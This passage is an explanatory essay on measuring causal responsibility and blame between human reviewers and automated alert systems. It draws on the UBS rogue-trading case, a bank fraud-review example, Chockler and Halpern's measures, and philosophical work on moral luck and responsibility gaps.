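Many of the warnings did not reach the right person. The trader, Kweku Adoboli, worked on a London desk that moved to a new division in April 2011 and came under a new supervisor in the United States. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the UK's financial regulator fined UBS £29.7 million, describes a computer system meant to alert supervisors to cancelled, amended and late trades. Its reports on Adoboli's exchange-traded funds went to his previous supervisor. Its reports on futures, where most of the losses arose, did not work until 26 August, and after that they went only to the traders. Fox Business' *UBS checks flawed at time of alleged rogue trades, UK court told* describes a witness's testimony that Adoboli received one of these reports and could sign off his own trades. The new supervisor could not have disregarded reports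 he never received, so his score for those alerts is undefined. His predecessor did receive some, and FINMA (2012), the Swiss regulator, found that he acknowledged them although the desk was no longer his responsibility.

The method better fits a decision made on 11 August 2011, when Johannes Zuidmeer, a contractor on the team reviewing the desk's profits and losses, let Adoboli hold back $1 billion of losses from the accounts. According to a Reuters trial report carried by MyJoyOnline, Zuidmeer testified that Adoboli had blamed conflicting bookings and that he accepted this explanation without investigating. He added that very volatile markets helped to explain the amount and that the control accounts were "in a mess".

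| Quantity | What the investigator would need |
|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of comparable discrepancies, at UBS and other banks, that proved to be concealed losses |
| Reliability of the warning | How often the accounts showed such a loss when it was real and when it was a booking error |
| Strength of his own evidence | How often honest and dishonest traders give an explanation like Adoboli's |
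| Available actions | Whether he could refuse the request, delay it or refer it to a manager |
| Payoffs | The cost of a check and the losses it could have prevented |

The FSA mentions a "high number of alerts" but not how many were false, and concealed trading on this scale is too rare for anyone to estimate its base rate from one bank's records. The third row is easier to assess. A trader hiding a loss would be at least as ready as an honest trader to blame a booking error, so the explanation was almost useless as evidence. The volatile market is also weak evidence, because it makes large hidden losses more likely as well as large mistakes. Zuidmeer's information share would then be close to zero, because he had added almost nothing to what the accounts already showed.

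Whether it was reasonable to accept the request depends mainly on the cost of checking. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough check would have cost $1 million and, if there was concealment, prevented $500 million of later losses. The check would have been worthwhile if the chance of concealment was above 1 in 500. By that standard, a $1 billion discrepancy seems to have warranted a check, unless such discrepancies were frequent and nearly always had innocent causes. FINMA found that unexplained amounts on the desk sometimes exceeded $1 billion from June 2011, so they may have been somewhat frequent.

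A person who saw only one minor warning might have had a better excuse. Suppose 1 in 10,000 such desks is hiding losses, and each warning sign is three times as likely on a dishonest desk as on an honest one. After one sign, the chance of concealment is about 1 in 3,300, too low to justify the check. After three independent signs, it is about 1 in 370, and the check is worthwhile. If three employees each see one sign, each can reasonably skip the check, even though the bank should have acted on their combined evidence. Something like this may have happened at UBS, where FINMA found that the control functions did not combine their information, though the signs there were probably not independent, since the same hidden positions would have produced several of them.

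The American supervisor, John DiBacco, saw several warning signs himself. Raghavan reports in *Manager tells court of 'risk seeking' on UBS desk* that Adoboli told DiBacco in June about a $200 million position that broke the desk's limits. DiBacco first replied "Well done", then told him to ask first in future. He ordered Adoboli to cut his risk in late July, and in August he learned of a futures trade that nobody had booked. The FSA found that on 19 August the desk's supervisor was also notified of unmatched internal trades. Management told Adoboli in writing that the practice was unacceptable but did not properly investigate it.

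An investigator would have to repeat the calculation for each of these dates, using only what DiBacco knew by then, because a response that was adequate in June might not have been adequate in late August. Douer and Meyer's measures do not cover decisions that develop over time. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) offers a model that does, though it applies the model to a simple sorting task rather than to months of supervision. Saad and Meyer found that an operator's responsibility can change sharply if something such as fatigue changes her ability to detect a problem, so an investigator using their model would also need to know the operator's condition on each date.

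## Check the result against counterfactual tests

A court or a customer will often ask whether the bank would still have lost the money if the reviewer had acted differently. An investigator can address that question by applying counterfactual tests to the loss itself. The average causal share and the information share do not measure the loss, so they cannot answer the question.

### The but-for test

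Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a result if the result would not have happened without it. In the running case, the reviewer could have blocked the payment, which would have kept the money in the bank. Her release therefore passes the test, as does the fraudster's order. The lack of a second check may not pass, because a second reviewer with the same alert and evidence would also have put the chance of fraud at 8% and released the payment. Another check would have helped only if it had turned up something new.

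The test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning more than one act was enough to produce it. Suppose a bank stops large payments only if two reviewers both block them, and both release a fraudulent payment. If either reviewer had blocked it, the other's release would still have sent the money, so neither release passes the test, although the two together caused the loss. The three marksmen in the London siege raise the same problem, because each fired a shot that would have killed the man by itself.

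One reply is to describe the result more exactly. Without the first reviewer's release, the money might have left a minute later, so that precise transfer would not have happened. Lagnado and colleagues reject this reply in the siege case because the inquest needed to explain why the man died, and small differences in how he died do not affect that. Likewise, the bank's loss would be the same if the money had left a minute later.

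### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They count an act as a cause if the result depends on it, either in the actual circumstances or after some permitted changes to them. The degree of responsibility is then:

Responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act decides the outcome. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and scores 1. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

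Blocking the large payment required both reviewers. Each scores 1/2 for releasing it, because one change (a block by the other) would have made her decision pivotal. If a block by either reviewer were enough, each would score 1. With ten reviewers, each would score 1/10 under the first rule and 1 under the second. A bank can therefore lower everyone's score by requiring more reviewers to agree before it blocks a payment, so an investigator who finds many low scores should ask who wrote the rule.

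In the running case, the reviewer scores 1 because changing her decision alone would have prevented the loss. The alert system scores 0 for this loss because she would have released the payment even without its alert.

### What she could have known

The score of 1 does not reflect what the reviewer knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge in a separate measure, the degree of blame. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

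The degree of blame is the responsibility a person could expect to have, averaged over the situations she considered possible before she acted. The reviewer faced two. There was an 8% chance that the payment was fraudulent, in which case releasing it would cause a loss, and a 92% chance that it was honest:

Blame = 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0 = 0.08

The degree of blame depends on whose knowledge the investigator uses. A review board that knows the payment was fraudulent would get 1 if it used its own knowledge. It could also use what the reviewer should have known. Suppose the bank's procedure required her to look up the receiving account, but she skipped this step, and the account was a day old. If new accounts are 20 times as common among frauds as among honest payments, the chance of fraud given the account's age would have been about 64%, and her degree of blame would be 0.64. Chockler and Halpern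 note that different legal theories have used what the investigator knows, what the person should have known, and what the person actually knew, so a board should say which it has chosen.

The degree of blame measures less than its name suggests, because by design it leaves out the person's intentions and the other actions she could have taken. Suppose an alert appears on a payment that looks to the reviewer like an average honest one, so that the chance of fraud is 45%. Blocking is the better choice. If she blocks the payment and it is honest, her degree of blame for obstructing a customer is 0.55. If she releases it and it is fraudulent, her degree of blame for the loss is 0.45. A board that punished people in proportion to these numbers would punish her more for the better decision. It is safer to use the measure to describe how likely the harm looked beforehand.

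### Four numbers for one decision

The reviewer who overrode the alert now has four scores, which are all compatible. She could have prevented the loss by herself (responsibility of 1), but the loss looked unlikely when she acted (degree of blame of 0.08). The best estimate rested mainly on her own evidence (information share of 79%), and releasing the payment was the best action given that estimate (reasonableness score of 1).

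In this case, her information share and her degree of blame move in opposite directions, so the 79% share should not be read as a large portion of the blame. Her strong evidence that the payment was honest raised her share and lowered the chance of fraud. With weaker evidence, an observation of 0 instead of −1.5, her share would have fallen to 38% and her degree of blame for releasing a fraud would have risen to 0.45. Her responsibility would still have been 1.

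### A fraud the system missed

On another day, the system raises no alert on a payment, and the reviewer's observation is 1.0, which is about 1.5 times as likely for a fraudulent payment as for an honest one. She releases the payment, and it turns out to be fraudulent. The formulas from the running case give an 8% chance of fraud from the missing alert alone, 27% from her evidence alone and 11% from both. Releasing was again the best action, since blocking becomes better only when the chance of fraud reaches 40%. Her information share is about 20%, and her degree of blame is 0.11.

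The operator's responsibility is 1, because blocking the payment would have saved the money. The system's is also 1, because if it had raised an alert, the same observation would have implied a nearly four in five chance of fraud, and she would have blocked the payment.

Each score is 1 because either an alert or a different decision by the reviewer would have been enough to prevent the loss. The scores can add up to 2 because the formula does not divide a fixed total between them, though whether blame itself has a fixed total is a separate question. Rescaling the scores to 50% each would wrongly suggest that either change alone would have prevented only half the loss.

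The system can score 1 without malfunctioning, because it misses about 31% of frauds even when it works as designed. The score also depends on how the reviewer would have responded to an alert. If she had never looked at the alerts, a missing one would have made no difference, and the system would score 0.

### When a block would have failed anyway

Suppose that on the day the reviewer overrode the alert, the bank's payment software had an unnoticed fault and would have sent the payment even if she had blocked it. Her release then fails the but-for test, because the bank would have lost the money whatever she did.

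Her degree of responsibility depends on how the investigator models the case. In a simple model, the money leaves if she releases the payment or if the fault defeats her block. Her decision would change the outcome only if the fault were repaired first, so she scores 1/2, and so does the fault. A more detailed model also includes how the money left. Because it left through her release and the fault had no effect, she scores 1 and the fault scores 0 in that model.

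Chockler and Halpern get the same pair of answers for two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's responsibility score is 1/2 in the simple model and 1 in the detailed one, where Billy's is 0. But her score of 1 depends on a scenario in which she does not throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses. If the investigator rules that scenario out as unreasonable, her score returns to 1/2. The equivalent at the bank is a block that succeeds despite the fault.

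None of these scores serves every purpose. The detailed model is the right one for establishing how the money left. The but-for test matters more for deciding whether the reviewer's choice cost the customer anything, and its answer is no. Engineers should repair the fault even if it scores 0. The reviewer's conduct deserves the same assessment whether or not there was a fault she could not have known about. If the money had already gone before she pressed the button, she would score 0 in either model.

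The count of changes also depends on the model. Lagnado and colleagues point out that it is sometimes unclear what should count as one change. In the bank that needs two blocks to stop a payment, suppose the second reviewer never opened the file. If the model counts opening the file and pressing "block" as two changes, the first reviewer's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although her own conduct is the same.

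The formula also treats all changes as equally large. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, another adds 100, and the porch collapses. The formula gives each person a score of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the contributions, which would give 0.9 and 0.1, and concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. An investigator should therefore publish the model with the score and check whether another reasonable model gives a different answer.

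### Chains of decisions

When decisions follow one another, changing one may change how everyone responds. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows how this can mislead an investigator. In one of its examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in his employer's water or wine. An assassin watches him put it in the water, then poisons the wine, and the employer dies.

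A widely used definition of causation counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the employer would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have seen the antidote and poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The definition proposed in the paper doesn't count his choice as a cause, because it allows no unnecessary changes and changing the assassin's act alone would have saved the employer.

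An investigator who assumes that everyone else would have acted the same way after a different decision would overstate what that decision could have achieved. A fraudster whose payment is blocked by a bank might send it through another channel. If a UBS supervisor had questioned Adoboli more closely in June 2011, Adoboli might have found another way to hide his losses.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also correct a flaw in the 1/(N + 1) score, which can give a person a lower score for being more careless. Suppose a payment that the reviewer holds in the morning comes back to her at noon for a final decision, and she releases a fraudulent payment in the morning. If she would have caught it at noon, she scores 1, because changing the morning decision would have been enough to stop it. If she would have released it at noon, both decisions would have to change, so she scores 1/2. Their method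 does not count the extra changes in a person's own conduct, so she scores 1 in both cases.

The choice of definition can make a large difference to responsibility scores. In their simulations of a card game between two teams, correcting two flaws in earlier definitions changed the players' scores. The maximum combined change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. Even one five-round game had 19 combinations of causes and accompanying changes. They found these by exhaustive search, which becomes impractical in longer sequences. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a selective tree search instead.

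Chance also complicates counterfactual tests, since a patient's condition, for example, depends on luck as well as treatment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) handles this by inferring which chance factors are consistent with what happened, changing one action, and replaying the rest many times. The paper tests the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in which an AI recommends one of eight treatments each round and a clinician accepts or overrides it.

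In one simulated case the treatment failed. At step 10 the clinician had followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation. The model estimated that if she had given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. It then divided this effect according to how it would have come about:

| Route from the different treatment to success | Part of the effect |
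|---|---|
| Changes in the patient's condition | 54.4% |
| Different later decisions by the AI | 26.5% |
| Different later decisions by the clinician | 19.1% |

The last two figures follow from the paper's totals. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the effect of later decisions with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which they could join. They suggest that a clinician might be expected to foresee how a treatment would affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond. She would then receive 73.5% of the blame for her action instead of all of it. Whether to excuse her for the AI's part is a judgement about what she could foresee. The calculation can't settle that judgement, but it does show how much it changes her share of the blame.

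The 82% also depends on assumptions that no amount of ordinary data can confirm. Suppose two treatments each save half of all patients, and a patient dies after receiving the first. The second would not have saved him if the same patients respond to both treatments, but it would have if it works for exactly those whom the first fails. Both possibilities fit the same survival rates. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such models by assuming a particular relationship between chance and outcomes, and they acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. They suggest reporting a range instead of one figure, although in the treatment example the range would run from 0% to 100%.

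### Whether the tests can help with design

Douer and Meyer rejected the 1/(N + 1) score for design work in their ResQu paper. They argue that the score is deterministic and applies to a known set of past actions and a known outcome, whereas a designer needs an average over uncertain future events. They add that people and machines usually do interdependent parts of a task. The two are seldom full substitutes, where either could do the whole job, or full complements, where both must succeed.

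Their conclusion is largely right, but these reasons don't quite establish it. The degree of blame is already an average over uncertain situations, and a designer could average the responsibility score over thousands of expected payments in the same way. The models can also represent interdependence. In the fraud with no alert, the reviewer's decision depended on both her evidence and the system's result, and the scores were still easy to calculate.

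More seriously, the averaged score would give the designer almost no information. A reviewer with full choice can always reverse the bank's action, so she scores 1 for every action, however good the system is. The table compares this score with two other measures for three alert systems in the running case.

| System's sensitivity (d′) | Reviewer's average responsibility for the action | Reviewer's average causal share | Payments where the opposite system result would change the action |
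|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85% | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 80% |

The last column also comes from a counterfactual test, but one applied to the system, and it does change with the system's quality. A designer could use it, and it is easier to explain than entropy. But calculating it requires knowing how the reviewer would have responded to a result she did not receive, which ordinary logs do not record. The measured causal share can be calculated from only the four counts of what happened with and without alerts, which is a better argument for Douer and Meyer's measure than the ones they give.

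They also say that the 1/(N + 1) score is unsuitable for dividing responsibility between a person and a system. That is true, since both can score 1, but the shares they assign to the reviewer and the system need not add up to 100% either.

### Which test answers which question

An investigator should decide which question to answer before choosing the measure. The figures below are for the alert the reviewer overrode and the fraud that triggered no alert, assuming a block would have worked in both cases.

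| Question | Measure | Alert overridden | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a different decision by the reviewer have prevented the loss? | But-for test | Yes | Yes |
| How close was her decision to being pivotal? | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| How likely did it look that her action would cause a loss? | Degree of blame | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| How much did her own evidence shape the best estimate? | Information share | 79% | 20% |
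| Was her action the best one, given what she knew? | Reasonableness score | 1 | 1 |
| How much do the bank's actions depend on her over many payments? | Average causal share | 42% | 42% |
| Through whose later decisions did her action take effect? | Division of the counterfactual effect | No later decisions | No later decisions |

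## Decide what a causal share says about blame

A review board with all these numbers still has to decide whether to blame anyone, and a small share can make that decision look easy. Suppose the bank buys a better alert system, with a sensitivity of 3, so that the reviewer's average causal share falls to 12%. She then releases a fraudulent payment, and her representative offers this argument:

1. A person's blame for an outcome is proportional to her causal contribution to it.
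2. The reviewer's contribution was small.
3. She therefore deserves little blame.

Some writers on the ethics of war reason in a similar way. According to Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, they hold that civilians are not liable to attack because civilians typically contribute very little to an unjust war. Sartorio questions their assumption that causation comes in degrees.

### What the 12% measures

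The reviewer's part in a single loss can be much larger than 12%, which is her average part in determining which payments the bank blocks. Suppose the system raised an alert on the fraudulent payment and she released it without opening the file. With the new system, about 87% of alerts point to real fraud, so a release like this leaves the bank about 23 points worse off, on average, than a block. The loss would not have happened without her release. Yet her information share is zero, because she had no evidence of her own to weigh against the alert. Both of her shares are therefore low even though she handled the payment very badly.

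In the running case, by contrast, the reviewer had an information share of 79% and made the best decision available. A board that assigned blame by information share would blame the careful reviewer instead of the careless one.

### Whether blame follows causation

Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, calls the argument's opening premise Proportionality. She finds it plausible but shows that it is hard to apply. In one case, two assassins who do not know about each other shoot a victim, and either bullet would have killed him. In another, the victim is hardier and dies only because both bullets hit him. The assassins do and intend the same things in both cases, but it is unclear in which case each assassin contributes more. It could be the first, because each bullet was enough to kill, or the second, because the victim would have lived if either assassin had not fired.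 Bernstein thinks both answers have good support and finds no clear rule for choosing between them.

The bank's two-reviewer rules raise the same problem. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, each reviewer gets a lower score when stopping a payment takes two blocks than when it takes one. Scoring each release by how close it came to being enough to send the payment would reverse that order, because under the two-block rule either release sends the money by itself.

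*How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) describes at least seven ways to measure causal contribution, based on such things as closeness in time, energy transferred and the strength of a causal power. It summarises an approach by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that compares how many of the separate causings of an outcome each act belongs to. For example, a payment might need release by a supervisor and either of two reviewers. If all three release it, the supervisor belongs to two sufficient combinations, one with each reviewer, and each reviewer belongs to one. The supervisor is then more of a cause, but the count does not show which of the three was careless.

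Baron and colleagues conclude that causation need not come in degrees, but Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that it does. A board does not have to resolve this disagreement, but anyone who says that blame is proportional to causal contribution should say which measure of contribution they mean.

### Why blame has no fixed total

The argument is especially tempting to anyone who commits what the philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy", which is to treat blame as a fixed amount that the parties must divide. Two people can each be fully to blame for the same outcome. Suppose two reviewers each let through an obvious fraud at the bank where it takes two blocks to stop a payment. Each knew what she was doing and ignored the same warning, and neither behaved any better because her colleague was careless too. Michael Zimmerman, who criticised the same mistake in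 1985, pointed out that if blame were divided this way, a wrongdoer could escape it just by inviting more people to take part.

Compensation is different, because the customer's loss has a fixed total. If the customer lost 10,000 dollars, the two reviewers should not each pay 10,000. Kaiserman argues in *Partial Liability* that a defendant should pay only to the degree that their *wrongdoing* contributed to the loss. Under that rule, the reviewer in the running case would owe nothing, despite her large share, because she did nothing wrong. The rule is a proposed reform of tort law. Even if courts adopted it, a defendant who paid 12% of the damages would not necessarily deserve 12% of the blame.

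### The best defence of proportionality

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, defend a more careful version of proportionality, which applies only when everything else relevant to responsibility is equal. They imagine two companies dumping chemicals into a river, where ten units are just enough to wipe out a species of fish. One company dumps nine units and the other dumps one. If both knew the same things and had the same alternatives, the one that dumped nine seems more responsible, and its larger contribution is the obvious explanation.

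Both companies were necessary for the extinction, so Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs reject any measure that automatically gives all necessary causes the same value. They also reject measures that reduce one party's contribution whenever someone adds another independent cause. If two companies each dump ten units, a third company that does the same should not make the first two less responsible. They therefore measure contribution by how close an act comes to being sufficient for the outcome.

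Chockler and Halpern's score fails both requirements. It gives 1 to the company that dumped nine units and 1 to the company that dumped one, and it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when a third company adds another lethal dose. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest why responsibility may still seem to shrink as more people contribute. If a thousand companies dump chemicals, dumping may become normal, and people who find it hard to resist a norm may have a partial excuse. Likewise, a reviewer whose whole team clicks through alerts may have some excuse because of the pressure to conform, but not because of the number of people who contributed.

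The defence is persuasive for cases like the river, but the representative's argument still fails because the average causal share does not meet the requirement about added causes. A careful reviewer who works alone has a share of 100%. If the bank installs an alert system that always reaches the same conclusions as she does, her share drops to zero, even though she examines every payment as carefully as before. So blame isn't proportional to the average causal share, even if it is proportional to some other measure of causal contribution.

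The condition that everything else is equal allows a board to compare two reviewers who had the same duties, knowledge and opportunities, but the representative needs to infer one reviewer's blame directly from her share.

Baron and colleagues offer an explanation of the river case that doesn't rely on degrees of causation. One polluter caused more pollution, whether or not it was more of a cause. On this approach, a reviewer who carelessly releases a large fraud might be more culpable than one who carelessly releases a small fraud, regardless of their shares in the bank's decisions.

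In *Two grounds of liability* (2021), Victor Tadros distinguishes responsibility for conduct, which depends on how strongly the conduct is connected to the person as an agent, from culpability, which consists in the vices that lead to it. To judge how culpable the reviewer was on his view, a board would have to ask whether laziness, indifference or something similar led to the release, and an entropy calculation provides no evidence about that.

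### When doing nothing is the fault

The argument that a low causal share excuses the operator is weakest when she is accused of doing nothing. Suppose a reviewer monitors payments that go through unless she steps in, and she spends the shift watching films. The system's output predicts every action the bank takes, so her share is zero. If she had done her job and sometimes intervened, her share would have been higher. Excusing her because her share is low would therefore mean excusing her because she neglected her job.

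The Tempe operator's case is similar. She contributed nothing to the driving for about five seconds before she looked up, and that was the main criticism of her. A pedestrian who saw the car coming and also did nothing would not have been at fault in the same way, because nobody had given the pedestrian the job of monitoring the car.

How serious an omission was depends on more than whether the person had a duty to act. Bernstein imagines two friends, one a martial arts expert and the other untrained, who watch a mugging on the subway. Together they could have stopped it, but neither could have alone. She thinks the expert is more responsible because he was more able to help. For the same reason, a reviewer who could have called the customer is more open to blame than one whose phone didn't work, even if both did nothing.

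### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions on blame. Under the control condition, a person is to blame only for what she had enough control over. Under the epistemic condition, she must also have known enough about what she was doing, or at least been able to find out. The facts about authority, reliability and uncertainty help determine whether an operator meets each condition.

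| Facts about | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could she have stopped the payment in the time she had? | Could she open the file or call the customer? |
| Reliability | Could she correct the system's errors? | What did she know about its error rates? |
| Uncertainty | Would any available action have prevented the loss? | How likely did fraud look when she acted? |

The two conditions can fail together or separately. A reviewer with three seconds per payment can neither learn enough to doubt the system nor act on a doubt. The reviewer in the running case had full control, since she could have blocked the payment, but she could not have known that it was fraudulent.

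The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* identifies two main disputes about knowledge, one of which is whether people can be to blame for wrongdoing when they are unaware that it is wrong. Suppose the bank requires its reviewers to look up the age of the receiving account, and one reviewer skips this because she never read the rule. If blame requires awareness, she is not to blame for skipping the check itself, though she might be for failing to read the rule. If it is enough that she should have known, a board can blame her directly for skipping the check, provided the bank made the rule easy to find.

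The other dispute is whether someone must foresee a consequence to be responsible for it. It seems better to ask whether the risk a reviewer could have recognised was too high to take, which in the bank's case means a chance of fraud above 40%. A reviewer never foresees that a particular release will cause a loss, only that it might. If knowing the risk were not enough, almost nobody who works with probabilities would be responsible for any harm. But counting every known risk, however small, would make all reviewers to blame for the frauds that careful work cannot catch.

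### When a good record excuses deference

Operators often defend themselves by saying that the system is usually right, and sometimes this excuses them completely. When the original system raises no alert, the chance of fraud is about 8%. If the reviewer's own evidence is three times as likely to come from a fraud as from an honest payment, the chance rises to about 20%, and she should still release the payment. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, she was still right to rely on the system.

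The same record, though accurate, does not excuse her if she also has evidence that is 20 times as likely to come from a fraud as from a legitimate payment. The chance of fraud is then about 62%, and she should block the payment. A customer's call to say that he never made the payment is probably stronger evidence than that.

A harder case is a reviewer who had no contrary evidence because she never looked for any. Whether the system's record excuses her depends on how much looking would have been worth. With the original system, a reviewer who combines the alerts with her own evidence earns the bank about 510 points more per 1,000 payments than one who follows every alert. With the better system, the gain is about 90 points. If examining a payment takes staff time worth 0.2 points, examining every payment is worthwhile under the original system, where it gains 0.51 points per payment, but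 not under the better one, where it gains 0.09.

A good record can therefore justify not checking, as it apparently did at the Israeli dairy, where almost every alert was true. But the bank usually decides whether checking is part of the reviewer's job. If it pays her to examine every payment and relies on her doing so, she should not stop without telling anyone, even if she is right that the examination is not worth the effort.

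The record must also come from conditions like the present ones. If the bank had told the reviewer that fraudsters had learned to evade the system, the system's earlier success would no longer excuse her reliance on it. If the bank knew this and did not tell her, that success would still excuse her, and the board should ask why the bank withheld the information.

### Two reviewers, one fraud

Suppose two reviewers each receive an alert from the original system and release the payment without looking further. Each accepted a 72% chance of fraud and, on average, left the bank about 16 points worse off than blocking the payment would have. One payment turns out to be fraudulent and the other honest. The reviewers made the same mistake, but probably only one will face an inquiry.

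The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in 1976 under the name "moral luck". Nagel observed that people generally think it wrong to blame others for what they cannot control, yet judge a reckless driver more harshly if a child happens to run into the road. Luck in how an action turns out is often called outcome luck or resultant luck.

The argument for blaming the two reviewers equally is that they had the same evidence, made the same choice and were equally careless, and the difference in results was outside their control. *Causation and Liability* applies this principle to legal liability, in an approach it calls "Kantian" because luck makes no difference. One possible rule it mentions would share liability for harms among everyone who acted negligently. At the bank, the reviewer whose careless release turned out well would then help pay for the fraud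 the other reviewer let through.

Bernstein presents the case for judging two negligent drivers differently when only one of them happens to hit and kill a pedestrian. Only that driver is responsible for a death, because only he caused one. She argues that if results never mattered, moral judgement would lose its connection with what people do to others.

In Williams's best-known example, a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel a special regret that a bystander would not, and people would think less of him if he felt nothing. Williams called this agent-regret. The reviewer in the running case might feel it too, and might reasonably want to apologise to the bank's customer, even though she made the best decision she could.

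These views conflict less than they seem to. The two careless reviewers can be equally at fault while one has more to answer for. A board could give them the same warning or retraining for the same conduct, and ask only the unlucky one to explain the loss to the customer.

People may also judge the unlucky reviewer more harshly partly because they treat the result as evidence of carelessness. Suppose 5% of overrides are careless, and 72% of careless overrides end in fraud, compared with 8% of careful ones. A board that knows only that an override ended in fraud should put the chance of carelessness at about 32%. If the payment proved honest, the chance is under 2%. A bad result is therefore a good reason to investigate. But once the board knows what evidence the reviewer had and what she did with it, it learns nothing more about her care from the result. To treat lucky and unlucky reviewers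 alike, the bank would also have to examine some overrides that ended well.

Luck can affect not only whether a harm occurs but also how much a person contributes to it, which Bernstein calls proportionality luck. If the bank installed its better alert system overnight, a reviewer's average share would fall from 42% to 12%. If blame were proportional to the share, the same careless release would deserve less than a third as much blame as the day before, because of a purchase she had no part in. *Causal contribution in war* raises a related difficulty about civilians who vote for a war or make munitions for it. The size of their contributions depends on circumstances outside their own actions and often does not match people's views about who is liable to attack.

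### Blame for an earlier choice

An operator who could do nothing at the critical moment may still be to blame for putting herself in that position. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame him because he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame back to a choice the person controlled.

Suppose the reviewer silences her alerts, and an hour later a flagged fraud goes through before she notices it. At the usual 60 payments an hour, the original system would have raised about 12 alerts in that hour, about eight of them on real frauds. If she knew roughly how reliable the alerts were, she could foresee that she would miss several frauds, though not this particular one. In the queue where only 1% of payments are fraudulent, she would miss fewer than five alerts in an hour, and on average less than half a real fraud. Silencing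 the alerts there would still be wrong if she had agreed to monitor them, but much less reckless.

Before blaming the operator for the loss because she silenced the alerts, a board should check whether silencing them made a difference. If the bank releases payments faster than she can read a file, she would have missed the fraud even with the alerts on. She may still deserve criticism for silencing them, but doing so did not cause this loss.

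The board also has to judge the earlier choice in light of its circumstances. A reviewer who skips training on a new type of fraud to go home early may be to blame for mistakes the training would have prevented. One who misses it because her manager scheduled her for a full shift at the same time probably isn't, and in that case the tracing leads to the manager.

More than one person bears responsibility for the Tempe crash. By the time the car sounded its alert, the operator could do almost nothing, but she could have turned off the television show she was streaming at any earlier point. Uber could have kept a second person in each car and checked its recordings of operators. Blaming either the operator or Uber for their choices does not excuse the other.

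The tracing of blame differs from the "tracing condition", one of two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed for "meaningful human control" over automated systems. As Baum and colleagues summarise them, the first condition is that the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people. The second, the tracing condition, is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand its capabilities and be in a suitable position to take responsibility. The condition concerns whether an organisation has put someone in a position to answer for the system, while the tracing of blame looks for an earlier fault in a particular person. An organisation could satisfy the condition even if nobody had done anything wrong.

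### When nobody seems to be to blame

Sometimes the operator lacked control and knowledge through no earlier fault of her own, and the designers did not expect the system to do what it did. *In the loop, out of sync* describes the dispute over such cases. Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007), who was writing about autonomous weapons, argued that these cases create a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody can justly be blamed. On this view, nobody can predict what a learning system will do, so blaming anyone for its actions is unjust unless people have suitably constrained it.

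Others reply that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover nearly all these cases. A designer may have failed to test a system properly, a company may have used it for something it was never built to do, and a manager may have ignored complaints about it. Any of them could be negligent or reckless without having predicted the particular error.

The bank's figures support this reply. Nobody could have known that the original system would miss a particular fraud, but the managers could know that it would miss fraud in about 61 of every 1,000 payments. They must therefore be ready to explain why they accepted that rate. Having to explain it does not make them guilty, and they may have a good explanation. Lowering the threshold to the midpoint would catch 29 more frauds but block 73 more honest payments. On the bank's points scale, that would gain 870 points and lose 1,460.

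The reply is less convincing when a system meets conditions that nobody could reasonably have tested for. The designers, the managers and the reviewer may all have acted sensibly, so there may be nobody to blame. That is not necessarily a problem. Even a perfect judge with all the bank's evidence would miss about 39 frauds in every 1,000 payments, and nobody would be at fault for those. The customers would still need compensation, and some philosophers would still require someone to answer for the harm even though nobody was at fault.

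A more troubling gap in responsibility can arise when many people each play a small part. In the example based on UBS, none of the three employees was to blame for ignoring a single warning sign, but the bank should have acted on the three together. Responsibility falls on whoever had the job of combining the warnings or, if nobody had that job, on the managers who designed the controls without it. If those managers could also use the proportionality argument, citing their own small causal shares, nobody would be responsible, and the gap would come from the argument rather than the technology.

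### Where a low share should lead

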